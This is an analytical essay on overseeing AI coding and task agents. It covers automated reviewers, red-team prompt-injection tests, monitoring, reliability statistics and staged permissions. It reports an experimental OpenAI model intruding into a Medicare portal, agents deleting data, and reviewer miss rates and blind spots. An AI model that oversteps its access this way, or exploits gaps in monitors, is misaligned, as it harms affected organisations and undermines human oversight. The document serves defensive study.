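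Codex also limits refusals differently, stopping the agent after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Auto mode's limit of twenty applies to the whole session, so a very long session can reach it through occasional false blocks. Counting only recent refusals avoids that problem.

If the reviewer refuses an action the user wants, the user can approve that exact action for one more attempt, which still goes through review. The approval doesn't cover similar actions later. Auto mode's reviewer sometimes misjudges whether an earlier approval covers a later action.

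Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would go outside the sandbox. If somebody leaves a live database login where the sandboxed agent can use it, the agent may be able to delete data without review. When too many routine requests go to review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox, for instance by adding a folder the agent may edit, before teaching the reviewer to approve those requests.

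### Tests that Anthropic paid for

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions to find where auto mode failed. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it on attacks it had kept secret. On the secret set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This improvement is good evidence that the reviewer hadn't simply been fitted to known examples. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do by itself.

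Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios containing text planted to hijack the agent, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

This result reflects the models more than the reviewers. Without any review, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without review, so OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. The attacks had been designed against an older Claude model, which probably didn't give Claude an advantage. But repeating one scenario ten times adds much less information than testing ten different scenarios, and a perfect score on 72 scenarios doesn't rule out failure on a few per cent of new ones. OpenAI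 had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

The programmer Willison (2026), who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for that year, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Harm in real sessions

Users care about how often an agent does serious harm that nobody asked for, and Anthropic's comparison of flagged production sessions comes closest to measuring this. The rate was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

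The comparison wasn't randomised, because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have differed from the start.

The rates among flagged sessions also don't show which mode had more harm overall, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If the safety system flagged 100 out of 1,000 manual sessions, a rate of 6.3% would mean about six harmful sessions. If it flagged 300 out of 1,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% would mean about seven. Auto mode would then have slightly more harm overall despite its lower rate among flagged sessions.

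Some differences may bias the comparison against auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about its customers, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. If auto mode sessions also contain more work in total, each had more chances to go wrong, and the comparison understates auto mode's advantage. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that switching a given team to auto mode would cut its serious incidents by more than half.

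Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. It may be, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. With a false block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked calls to find out how much harm the reviewer prevented.

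The customers in the post don't rely on auto mode for everything. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each call himself when the agent works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands outright, so blocking them doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement.

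### Logs, alerts and samples

Monitoring begins with a log. A useful log records each of the agent's tool calls in full, with the time, the credential used and the result, so that someone can later work out what changed and undo it. Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that it would be very dangerous to let employees build their own agent workflows without such records. A log doesn't prevent harm, and it can help end harm sooner only if a person or program reads it.

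An alert notifies someone as soon as a certain event appears in the log, such as more than twenty refunds in an hour. It can cut the delay to seconds, but only for events that somebody anticipated. Alerts also have false positives. If an agent made 10,000 harmless calls a day and a monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of them, it would send 40 alerts a day, and whoever received them could develop the same fatigue as people who answer permission prompts.

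Sampling can find problems that nobody anticipated, because a person reads a random selection of runs from start to finish. However, it is better at finding repeated mistakes than rare ones. If a company reads 2% of its runs and the agent deleted a customer's files in only one of them, the company has a 2% chance of finding the deletion. If the agent misread a refund policy in 50 runs, the chance of finding at least one of those mistakes is about 64%.

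Monitoring can also cover the agent's reasoning, the text that some models write before they act. Anthropic considers this a useful complement to auto mode because an action can look harmless even when the reasoning behind it isn't. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, and that this risk needs separate monitoring.

Whichever method a company uses, the delay that matters runs from the harmful action until someone who can repair the damage acts. It includes the time taken to notice the problem and to tell that person, so a fast alert achieves little if it sits unread over a weekend.

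### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics. Instead, the model gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

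Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The access took place before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, after another 29 days. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

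The confirmation came 88 days after the access. Better detection could have removed most of the first 54 days, but the other 34 came after OpenAI knew. An agreed contact at the agency and a deadline for notifying it would probably have shortened that second period. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the company should have responded better.

OpenAI found the access by searching records of earlier runs, not through an alert. It was looking for other victims after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The evidence had been in the logs, which cover billions of runs, for weeks. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* puts the material under review at 50 petabytes, or about 50 million gigabytes, and the cost at more than US$500,000 a day, even with AI doing much of the reading.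 By then, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations. Reviewing all the logs afterwards is slow and expensive, but it also uncovered activity on other Australian government sites.

Services Australia, which owns the portal, also missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for giving no notice before 10 September, but also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. Services Australia could more easily recognise strange commands on its own server than OpenAI could find them among billions of runs. But only OpenAI could have stopped the agent itself or prevented it from contacting the portal.

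The delay did no known harm to patients, but it left the portal vulnerable. Services Australia could still confirm the weakness in mid-September, so anyone else who found it over the summer could have exploited it too.

OpenAI's first notice, emailed on 10 September, also wrongly said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its passwords. The notice contained this error even though OpenAI sent it four weeks after recording the incident. If OpenAI had sent a short warning in August and corrected it later, Services Australia could have started closing the security hole a month earlier.

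## Matching permission and review to reliability

A review takes time or money even when the action is harmless, so a company can't sensibly review everything an agent does. Which actions deserve a review depends on how often the agent gets that kind of action wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how often the reviewer catches it.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, q the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per action is pL. With review, the company pays c every time and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer misses a harmful action, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − q)L. Review is the cheaper option when

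p > c / (qL)

This is a variant of the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits to Murphy's work in 1977 and later authors. In the standard model, a review that costs a fifth of the loss it prevents is worth doing when the chance of a fault is above a fifth. This assumes the reviewer catches every fault. Dividing the threshold by q, the reviewer's catch rate, accounts for missed faults, so halving the catch rate doubles the threshold.

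This example assumes that a review costs $2, which is two minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. It uses the catch rates Anthropic reported, 13.6% for its human testers and 89% for Claude Code's automated reviewer. All these values are illustrative, as is applying those two rates to deletions and refunds.

| Harmful action | Loss | Review pays above (catch rate 13.6%) | Review pays above (catch rate 89%) |
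|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data | $50,000 | 1 harmful action in 3,400 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Issuing a wrong refund | $50 | 29% of actions harmful | 4.5% |

The weaker reviewer is worth $2 per refund only if the agent gets nearly 30% of refunds wrong, and an agent with that error rate shouldn't be issuing refunds.

If one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, the expected loss per deletion is $50 without review, about $43 after the weaker reviewer and $5.50 after the stronger one, plus $2 for either review. A permission scope that caps the loss from a harmful deletion at $50 reduces the expected loss to 5 cents without a reviewer, so adding a $2 review would save at most 5 cents. The delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion limits losses in this way, since restoring a volume within 48 hours costs far less than rebuilding its contents.

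A bad estimate of the agent's reliability also adds less expected loss under a cap. If the agent fails ten times as often as its owner estimated, the expected loss rises from $5.50 to $55 with the stronger reviewer, but only from 5 cents to 50 cents with the cap.

Assuming that both reviewers cost $2 is unrealistic. A tester who clicks "accept" in a second costs about 2 cents, and a person who spends two minutes on a list of branches probably catches more than 13.6% of the bad ones. Automated review can cost far less than a person's time. At 2 cents a review and an 89% catch rate, checking $50 refunds saves money if more than about one in 2,200 is wrong, so a company can afford automated review for many ordinary actions that would never be worth a person's time.

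### The same agent at five times the volume

The rule applies to one action at a time, but a company also has to be able to bear the total loss. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a refund agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong, at $200 per error, for a company willing to lose $300,000 a year. In a pilot with 300 refunds a day, the agent would lose $219,000 a year without any review. Because that is already within budget, the pilot doesn't show whether the company's reviewers are any good.

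At 1,644 refunds a day, with the agent's reliability unchanged, the loss without review is $1.2 million. The company's staff can review 600 of these a day, about a third, and they catch 85% of the bad refunds they review. They therefore stop 31% of all bad refunds, and the loss is still about $828,000.

Automated checks that pass suspicious refunds to a person do much better. They stop 72% of bad refunds and bring the loss to $333,033, which is 11% over the limit. This is also the most profitable design Srivastava considers. Adding a $100 cap on each refund, which he assumes halves the average loss, cuts the total loss to $166,517 and meets the limit, but it also cuts the agent's net value by about $430,000 a year. Holding volume to 1,400 refunds a day also meets the limit and costs less than the cap.

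Srivastava labels these figures as synthetic, but they illustrate why a small cap can help more than a better reviewer, and why the cap still has a downside.

### Catch rates belong to the test that produced them

Auto mode's catch rate was 89% in Anthropic's experiment but 19% on the vague requests that Ji and colleagues wrote. A company that assumed 89% for its $50,000 deletions would expect to lose $5.50 on each, but at 19% the expected loss is $40.50.

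Vague requests also make the agent less reliable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 142 of the agent's 253 actions in that test, or 56%, were harmful. Because vague requests raise p and lower q, someone who takes p from clear requests and q from obviously dangerous commands will set p too low and q too high, and both errors understate the risk.

Srivastava proposes crediting a reviewer only with the catch rate measured in tests at the proposed scale and level of autonomy, or with a discounted rate where someone has justified applying a result from other conditions. He also uses the lower confidence bound rather than the observed rate. A reviewer that catches all of 29 planted harmful actions has shown a catch rate of at least 90%, at 95% confidence. Showing a catch rate of at least 95% at the same confidence requires catching all of 59.

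The catch rate can also fall during the day, as it did among Anthropic's testers, from about 17% to about 5%. In the $50,000 example, a $2 review is worth its cost at a 17% catch rate if more than one action in 4,250 is harmful. At 5%, more than one in 1,250 must be harmful. If one deletion in 2,000 is harmful, the review is therefore worth its cost in the morning but not by the afternoon.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates how fatigue affects a reviewer who is asked about every action. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. If all 125 agent actions go to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% if only the riskiest 64% of actions are sent, because the reviewer is less tired when the dangerous ones arrive. Turan acknowledges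 that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and no real person starts out perfect. But the testers' performance also declined, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer.

Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 87 safe in the "pragmatic" role but only 45 in the "cautious" role. Human reviewers presumably disagree too, so a company has to decide what counts as harmful before it can estimate p.

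### When both reviewers miss the same action

Adding a second reviewer to a weak one may help little, because both can miss the same commands. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% overall, but only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. With so few catches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but that whole range is below 13.6%.

With the overlap that Anthropic found, adding a $2 human check behind the automated reviewer pays for itself only when more than about one deletion in 140 is harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the check costs $2 and saves about 28 cents. Multiplying the two miss rates ignores the overlap and would put the threshold at about one in 370. For the same reason, Srivastava counts only the second check's catch rate among the actions that got past the first.

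Agents and automated reviewers can also share blind spots, particularly if both are language models trained on similar text. A model that reads "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history may approve another model's decision to do it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer and the agent fail independently. Auto mode's published miss rates, 17% on real overeager actions and 11% on planted commands, would give a ratio of about 1.5. This is only a rough indication, because the planted commands were also more obvious.

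The paper cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, when a company upgrades both its agent and its reviewer, each may perform better alone, but the reviewer may become a less independent check. The paper recommends measuring the ratio again after every change of model. Spending caps and read-only logins don't have this problem because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

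### What a wrong refusal costs

A reviewer that blocks harmless actions wastes the agent's time and often a person's. If f is the false block rate and w is the cost of each false block, review adds (1 − p)fw to the expected cost of every action. Suppose the stronger reviewer blocks 8.5% of harmless refunds, and each false block costs $20 in staff time and annoyed customers. Review then pays only if more than 8% of refunds are wrong, up from 4.5%.

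How strict a review should be depends on the loss that a missed harmful action would cause. In auto mode, the fast filter alone misses fewer harmful actions than the full reviewer but blocks many more harmless ones. At the rates Anthropic published, if a false block costs $5 and one action in 1,000 is harmful, the fast filter alone is the better choice for losses above roughly $3,900, and the full reviewer is better below that. So a company would want the fast filter alone for deleting databases and the full reviewer for running tests. The $3,900 figure isn't reliable, because the miss rates come from 52 actions.

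Reviewers who can edit an agent's work may introduce mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this in a similar rule for software that reads figures off financial documents. The rule uses the chance that a figure is still wrong after review, including any error the reviewer introduced. Review is worthwhile only when the original chance of error exceeds that remaining chance plus c/L. If one figure in 500 is wrong after review, reviewing the output of software that gets one in 1,000 wrong makes the results worse, however little effort the review takes.

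An unreviewed mistake can also cause further ones, for example when an agent records a wrong account number and makes ten payments to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm of each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If the harm per action starts at about a third of the cost of a review, none of the agent's actions would be reviewed under the simple rule, but at the paper's assumed rate of spread, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of them. If the harm starts at 80% of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review nearly all of them. The model assumes that review removes all the harm, so it overstates the benefit of review.

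### When an average is the wrong guide

A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million both have an expected loss of $50. A company with $5 million in the bank can survive the first loss but not the second. Expected loss is a sensible guide only for losses that a company can survive repeatedly.

Small risks also add up over many actions. If one deletion in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer catches 89% of the harmful ones, about one deletion in 9,000 still destroys something. Over 10,000 deletions, the chance of at least one such loss is about two in three. If that loss is the only copy of a company's customer records, the thousands of harmless deletions don't make up for it.

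For losses like these, a fixed limit is better than a calculation. The agent doesn't get permission to delete the last backup or empty the main bank account, no matter how good its record is or how much time it would save. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat any decline in their safety scores as a hard constraint that good scores elsewhere can't offset. Srivastava's framework has vetoes that apply before any calculation, so a design that fails the loss check is rejected even if its projected profits are high.

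When a fixed limit bars an agent from an action, a person has to do it instead, and people also delete the wrong things. So the limit should cover few actions and, where possible, apply to people too. For example, a database that keeps deleted data for a week protects the company from mistaken deletions by either an agent or a person.

### Which check suits which action

The table applies this reasoning to some typical actions. A "good record" means that, when tested on this kind of action, the agent caused harm rarely enough to be acceptable given the possible loss.

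| Kind of action | Agent with a good record | Agent with a poor record or none |
|---|---|---|
| Reading non-sensitive data, such as listing branches | Runs alone, with a log | Runs alone, with a log; a person samples the results |
| Changing its own copy of the work, such as editing project files | Runs alone; tests check the result | Runs alone; a person reviews the result before anyone uses it |
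| Reversible change that affects others, such as restarting a shared service | Automated review, an alert and a tested way to undo it | Human approval |
| Irreversible action with a small loss, such as a $50 refund | Runs alone under a cap on each refund and on the daily total | Automated review under lower caps |
| Irreversible action with a large but survivable loss, such as deleting a colleague's unmerged branch | Delay or backup first; if neither is possible, automated review and a well-explained human approval | Agent prepares the action and a person carries it out |
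| Loss the organisation couldn't survive, such as wiping live data and every backup | No permission | No permission |

Measured reliability makes little difference in the first row of the table, where even an unreliable agent can list branches without doing harm, or in the last row, where even a reliable agent shouldn't be able to wipe every backup. It matters most in the middle rows, so a company should spend its testing budget there.

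The easiest improvement is often to move an action up the table. For example, deleting a branch is reversible if there is a backup, so the company can use a weaker check. Access to sensitive data moves an action down the table because nobody can undo a leak. An agent that can read customer records and send email belongs in the fifth row, even if each read looks harmless.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar division, leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending people any that are irreversible, high-impact, novel, or about which the agent has low confidence. The confidence criterion is less useful than it sounds, because many agents' confidence poorly distinguishes their successes from their failures.

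Some actions can't wait for a person to approve them. If an attacker is copying data from a server, the theft may be over before anyone approves disconnecting it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that a named person decide in advance which urgent actions the agent may take without waiting for approval, and limit these to actions the organisation can reverse in time. For example, the agent might block an internet address, with the block expiring automatically after an hour.

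### Output that a person reviews and output that is final

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that replace one. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestion before it takes effect, so an inconsistent suggestion is an annoyance. A customer service agent's refund is final once the agent issues it. They write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. They think this explains why coding assistants became so popular despite being rather unreliable.

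The distinction depends heavily on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, and calling an agent an assistant doesn't establish that anyone is checking its work. If an agent gets 10% of its work wrong and its reviewer catches 13.6% of the mistakes, 8.6% of the work is still wrong when it takes effect, which is little better than no review. To raise the share of correct work from 90% to 99.9%, the reviewer would have to catch 99 of every 100 mistakes. The 13.6% rate comes from testers reviewing dangerous commands in approval prompts. Programmers checking ordinary code surely do better, because they can run it.

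One agent can also do both kinds of work in the same session. When a coding agent edits a file in its own branch, the programmer can read the change before merging it, but when it deletes a remote branch, the deletion takes effect immediately. "Assistant" therefore describes the agent's role in the edit but not in the deletion. A single reliability requirement for the whole product will be too high for the edit or too low for the deletion.

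### Autonomy levels

Several groups have published scales of autonomy for AI agents, in the tradition of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares the work. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user. At level 4 it needs the user only to approve certain actions or help when it gets stuck. At level 5 the user is an observer with an emergency off-switch.

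The paper mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a limited one can run alone on a simple task. This usefully corrects the assumption that better agents must get more freedom. It also means that an agent's level of autonomy doesn't by itself show whether the agent is reliable enough for that level.

They do propose a test that connects the two. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, the evaluator repeats the tasks with increasing help from a user until it does, and sets the level by how much help it needed. This ties the level to measured performance, but the authors don't specify the success rate, and the test doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. An agent that passes at 95% would count as level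 5 whether the other 5% were misspelled headings or deleted databases. The result is better understood as the most autonomy an agent can handle on those tasks than as the amount it should have.

Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. The evidence would have to show that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The level describes how often the agent involves the user, so an agent could qualify while doing the work badly.

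The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the scale by Feng and colleagues with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of the Morris scale, but the user at level 3 of the Feng scale. A contract that specifies a "consultant-level agent" could therefore refer to either level.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That is reasonable, but the scheme sets controls for a level someone has already chosen and doesn't use the agent's failure rate to choose that level.

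*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses its own scale, from manual work at level 0 to full autonomy at level 4, and assigns a maximum level to each action rather than to the agent. For example, merging generated code that handles logins is limited to level 2, where a person approves each action. The limit depends on how severe and reversible a mistake would be, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. The paper calls for measuring the check, including how much its errors overlap with the agent's, but doesn't include the agent's own failure rate among the criteria.

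Srivastava's framework comes closest to using measured reliability. It accepts a measured upper limit on the agent's error rate as one input to the risk rating. Evidence from an agent that only recommends refunds doesn't count towards letting it issue them. Srivastava calls his cut-off values prototype policy, and nobody has yet tested them in a real organisation.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build protective systems have had a more demanding scheme for decades. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how dependable a protective function must be. One such function is closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The main standard, IEC 61508, has separate requirements for what the function must do and for the probability that it will do it properly, as Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory*.

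Engineers first analyse the hazards, and the size of the risk determines the target SIL, which the ILO Encyclopaedia defines by a target failure measure. They then have to show that the system meets that target. The engineering company ABB calls this step verification, and it includes calculating how often the function will fail.

IEC 62061, a related standard for machinery, sets strict limits. According to Pilz's *IEC 62061*, SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. SIL 3 requires less than one in 10 million hours, or over 1,100 years.

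In their letter to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the researchers at Princeton University recommend IEC 61508 as a model for agents and ask for guidance that would similarly link reliability requirements to particular uses. The principle carries over well, but the numerical limits that Pilz lists don't, because they are for random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. An agent that misreads "old branches" may well make the same mistake every time somebody types the same request. Engineers call this a systematic failure and control it largely through design and testing, since failure rates for worn parts don't cover it.

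A SIL also applies to the protective function, not to the machinery it guards. The equivalent for an agent would be a requirement on the automated reviewer, the approver or the spending cap. Under such a requirement, a company that wants to let an unreliable agent delete data would need evidence that its safeguard stops harmful deletions. For a reviewer, the evidence would be the share of harmful deletions it catches, measured on deletions like the company's own. For a cap or a delay, the company can try a harmful deletion on a test system and check whether the data can be recovered.

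## Widening and withdrawing an agent's permissions

A new agent has no record on a company's own work and can build one only by doing that work. The company can therefore widen the agent's permissions in steps, so that each step provides evidence about whether to take the next while the possible harm stays small. Some of that evidence may count against the agent, so the company also has to decide in advance what would lead it to withdraw a permission.

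### From observing to acting alone

The table describes four steps for an agent that handles refunds.

| Step | What the agent does | What it must show to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Records the refund it would issue; nobody uses the result | Its decisions hold up against those of careful staff, on difficult requests as well as ordinary ones | There is no lower step, so the company repairs the agent or drops it |
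| Propose | Suggests a refund, which a person issues | Independent checks on a random sample find few wrong suggestions | More wrong suggestions than in the observation step |
| Act with approval | Issues the refund once a person accepts it | It uses the payment system correctly, and approvers catch enough planted errors | A payment that differs from the one the person accepted |
| Act within limits | Issues refunds alone, under a cap | Its failure rate stays low enough to justify raising the cap | One serious failure, too many small ones, a broken safeguard, or a new model, prompt or tool |

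An agent that only observes can't issue wrong refunds, but observing doesn't show what would happen if its decisions were carried out. For example, if the agent would have turned a customer down, nobody learns how that customer would have argued back. Staff also make mistakes, so someone has to examine each mismatch between their decisions and the agent's before counting it against the agent.

At the second step, staff may accept suggestions without checking them, so their acceptance rate is a poor measure of the agent's reliability. A better measure is how often the agent's suggestions match the decisions of another employee who handles a sample of the same requests without seeing the suggestions.

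Srivastava's rule is that an agent's proposals don't count towards letting it issue refunds. A practical reason for this is that an agent that only proposes refunds has never used the payment system. When a payment request times out, the refund may still have gone through, so an agent that tries again could pay the customer twice. Acting with approval exposes faults like this while a person is still watching each payment.

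Once the agent acts alone, the company should change one limit at a time. If it raises the cap from £20 to £50 and adds a new type of refund in the same week, it won't know which change caused any rise in errors. Harmless actions, such as listing branches, can skip the early steps.

Even good agents fail occasionally, so the rule for withdrawing permission has to allow for some failures. If a company accepts one wrong refund in 1,000 and the agent issues 300 refunds a day, it should expect about nine wrong refunds in 30 days. Suppose it withdraws permission when there are 17 in that period. An agent that still meets the accepted rate will trigger the rule by chance about once in 90 months. If the failure rate doubles, the rule has about a 60% chance of being triggered in any given month. Counting failures works for small losses, but the company should stop an agent with a £50 cap as soon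 as it issues a single £5,000 refund, because the cap has failed.

Official guidance recommends gradual deployment but leaves each organisation to set its own numbers. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, suggests controlling a rollout by limiting who may use the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually.

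The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers AI in general. In it, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is reliable before deploying it, to document how far their results generalise, and to have a way to deactivate the system if it performs badly. When NIST later asked for public comments on the security of agents, the researchers at Princeton University recommended reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it moves from a sandbox to production, with stricter thresholds for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

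### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent has completed n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would have produced a record with no failures less than 5% of the time.

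Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a range bounded by these two rates for agents working alone in high-stakes settings. The refund agent would reach 3,000 trials in ten days and 300,000 in under three years. An agent that makes eight irreversible calls a day would need just over a year to reach 3,000 and about a century to reach 300,000.

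A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the agent then needs about 4,700 trials to show the same 1 in 1,000. If a team can restart the count after every failure, all but the worst agents will eventually produce 3,000 clean trials in a row. Repairing the agent first makes a restart more reasonable, but each new version gets another chance to pass by luck. If a team tries 14 versions that each fail on average once in 1,000 trials, the chance that at least one has a clean run of 3,000 is about half.

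Requiring a clean record can also reject good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 3,000 trials fails a third as often as the 1 in 1,000 standard allows, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 3,000-trial test. A company that can afford more trials should run a longer test and decide beforehand how many failures it will tolerate.

### When a clean record misleads

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of similar tasks aren't independent. If a company runs 30 tasks 100 times each and the agent always gives the same result on a given task, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

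For agents between these extremes, statisticians use an approximate effective number of trials:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the results of runs on the same task agree. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, and the bound is about 1.1%. The company can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so it has to use other tests in which the agent sometimes failed.

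An agent's record in ordinary conditions also may not predict what it will do in rare ones. The PocketOS agent did its damage after it ran into mismatched login details and found a powerful token. Thousands of clean runs in folders with no stray token would have been poor evidence of what it would do when it found one.

Creating rare conditions in tests is quicker than waiting for them to occur. Suppose an agent comes across a stray access token in one task in 500. A company can plant a harmless fake token in 60 varied test tasks, and if the agent never uses one, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 5%. Stray tokens then add less than 1 in 10,000 to its overall failure rate. Waiting for 60 real tokens would take about 30,000 tasks. But testing this way works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, and the company has to know roughly how often they occur.

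### What to test again after an update

The bound also assumes the agent stays the same. The letter from Princeton University warns that each model update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal, and recommends retesting at regular intervals.

A version that differs only slightly from its predecessor probably behaves much like it, so the old record is a reasonable basis for deciding where the new version starts. It might start by acting with approval instead of observing, then earn the last step again. Read strictly, the rule resets the count to zero after even a small change to the agent's instructions, which is too strict. At eight irreversible calls a day, an agent needs more than a year to reach 3,000, and the next update would nearly always arrive first, so almost no agent would finish.

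How much to retest depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | All the old test tasks, the planted dangerous situations, and the reviewer's catch rate on the new model's mistakes |
| New instructions | The tasks they concern, a sample of other tasks, and requests that conflict with them |
| New tool or wider credential | The worst single call it allows, and its combinations with the agent's existing tools |
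| New reviewer or approval screen | Catch rate and false block rate |
| New users, data or volume | A fresh sample of real tasks, and the load on human approvers |

Running the old and new versions on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison, because neither gets an easier set. Mistakes that only the new version makes deserve the closest attention, since the company designed its limits around the old version's mistakes. Combinations of tools, such as customer records and an email account, are easy to overlook because an agent may handle each tool well in separate tests.

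### How Anthropic released auto mode

Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode in stages. The mode replaces approval of each action with an automated reviewer. It began as a research preview for Team plan customers on 24 March 2026, according to AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026). Anthropic warned in its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the reviewer might still allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent was unclear.

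The evidence Anthropic had published was good enough for a preview of auto mode. Users had to turn it on, and even with a 17% miss rate, it was a clear improvement for those who had been running Claude Code with no checks. But when Anthropic announced the preview, it also promised access for enterprise and API customers within days, too soon for the preview to produce much evidence. Anthropic had apparently planned that expansion before it had any results from the preview users.

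The next, much bigger step came on 14 August, when new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began running in auto mode by default. People who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, and Team administrators' settings stayed in force.

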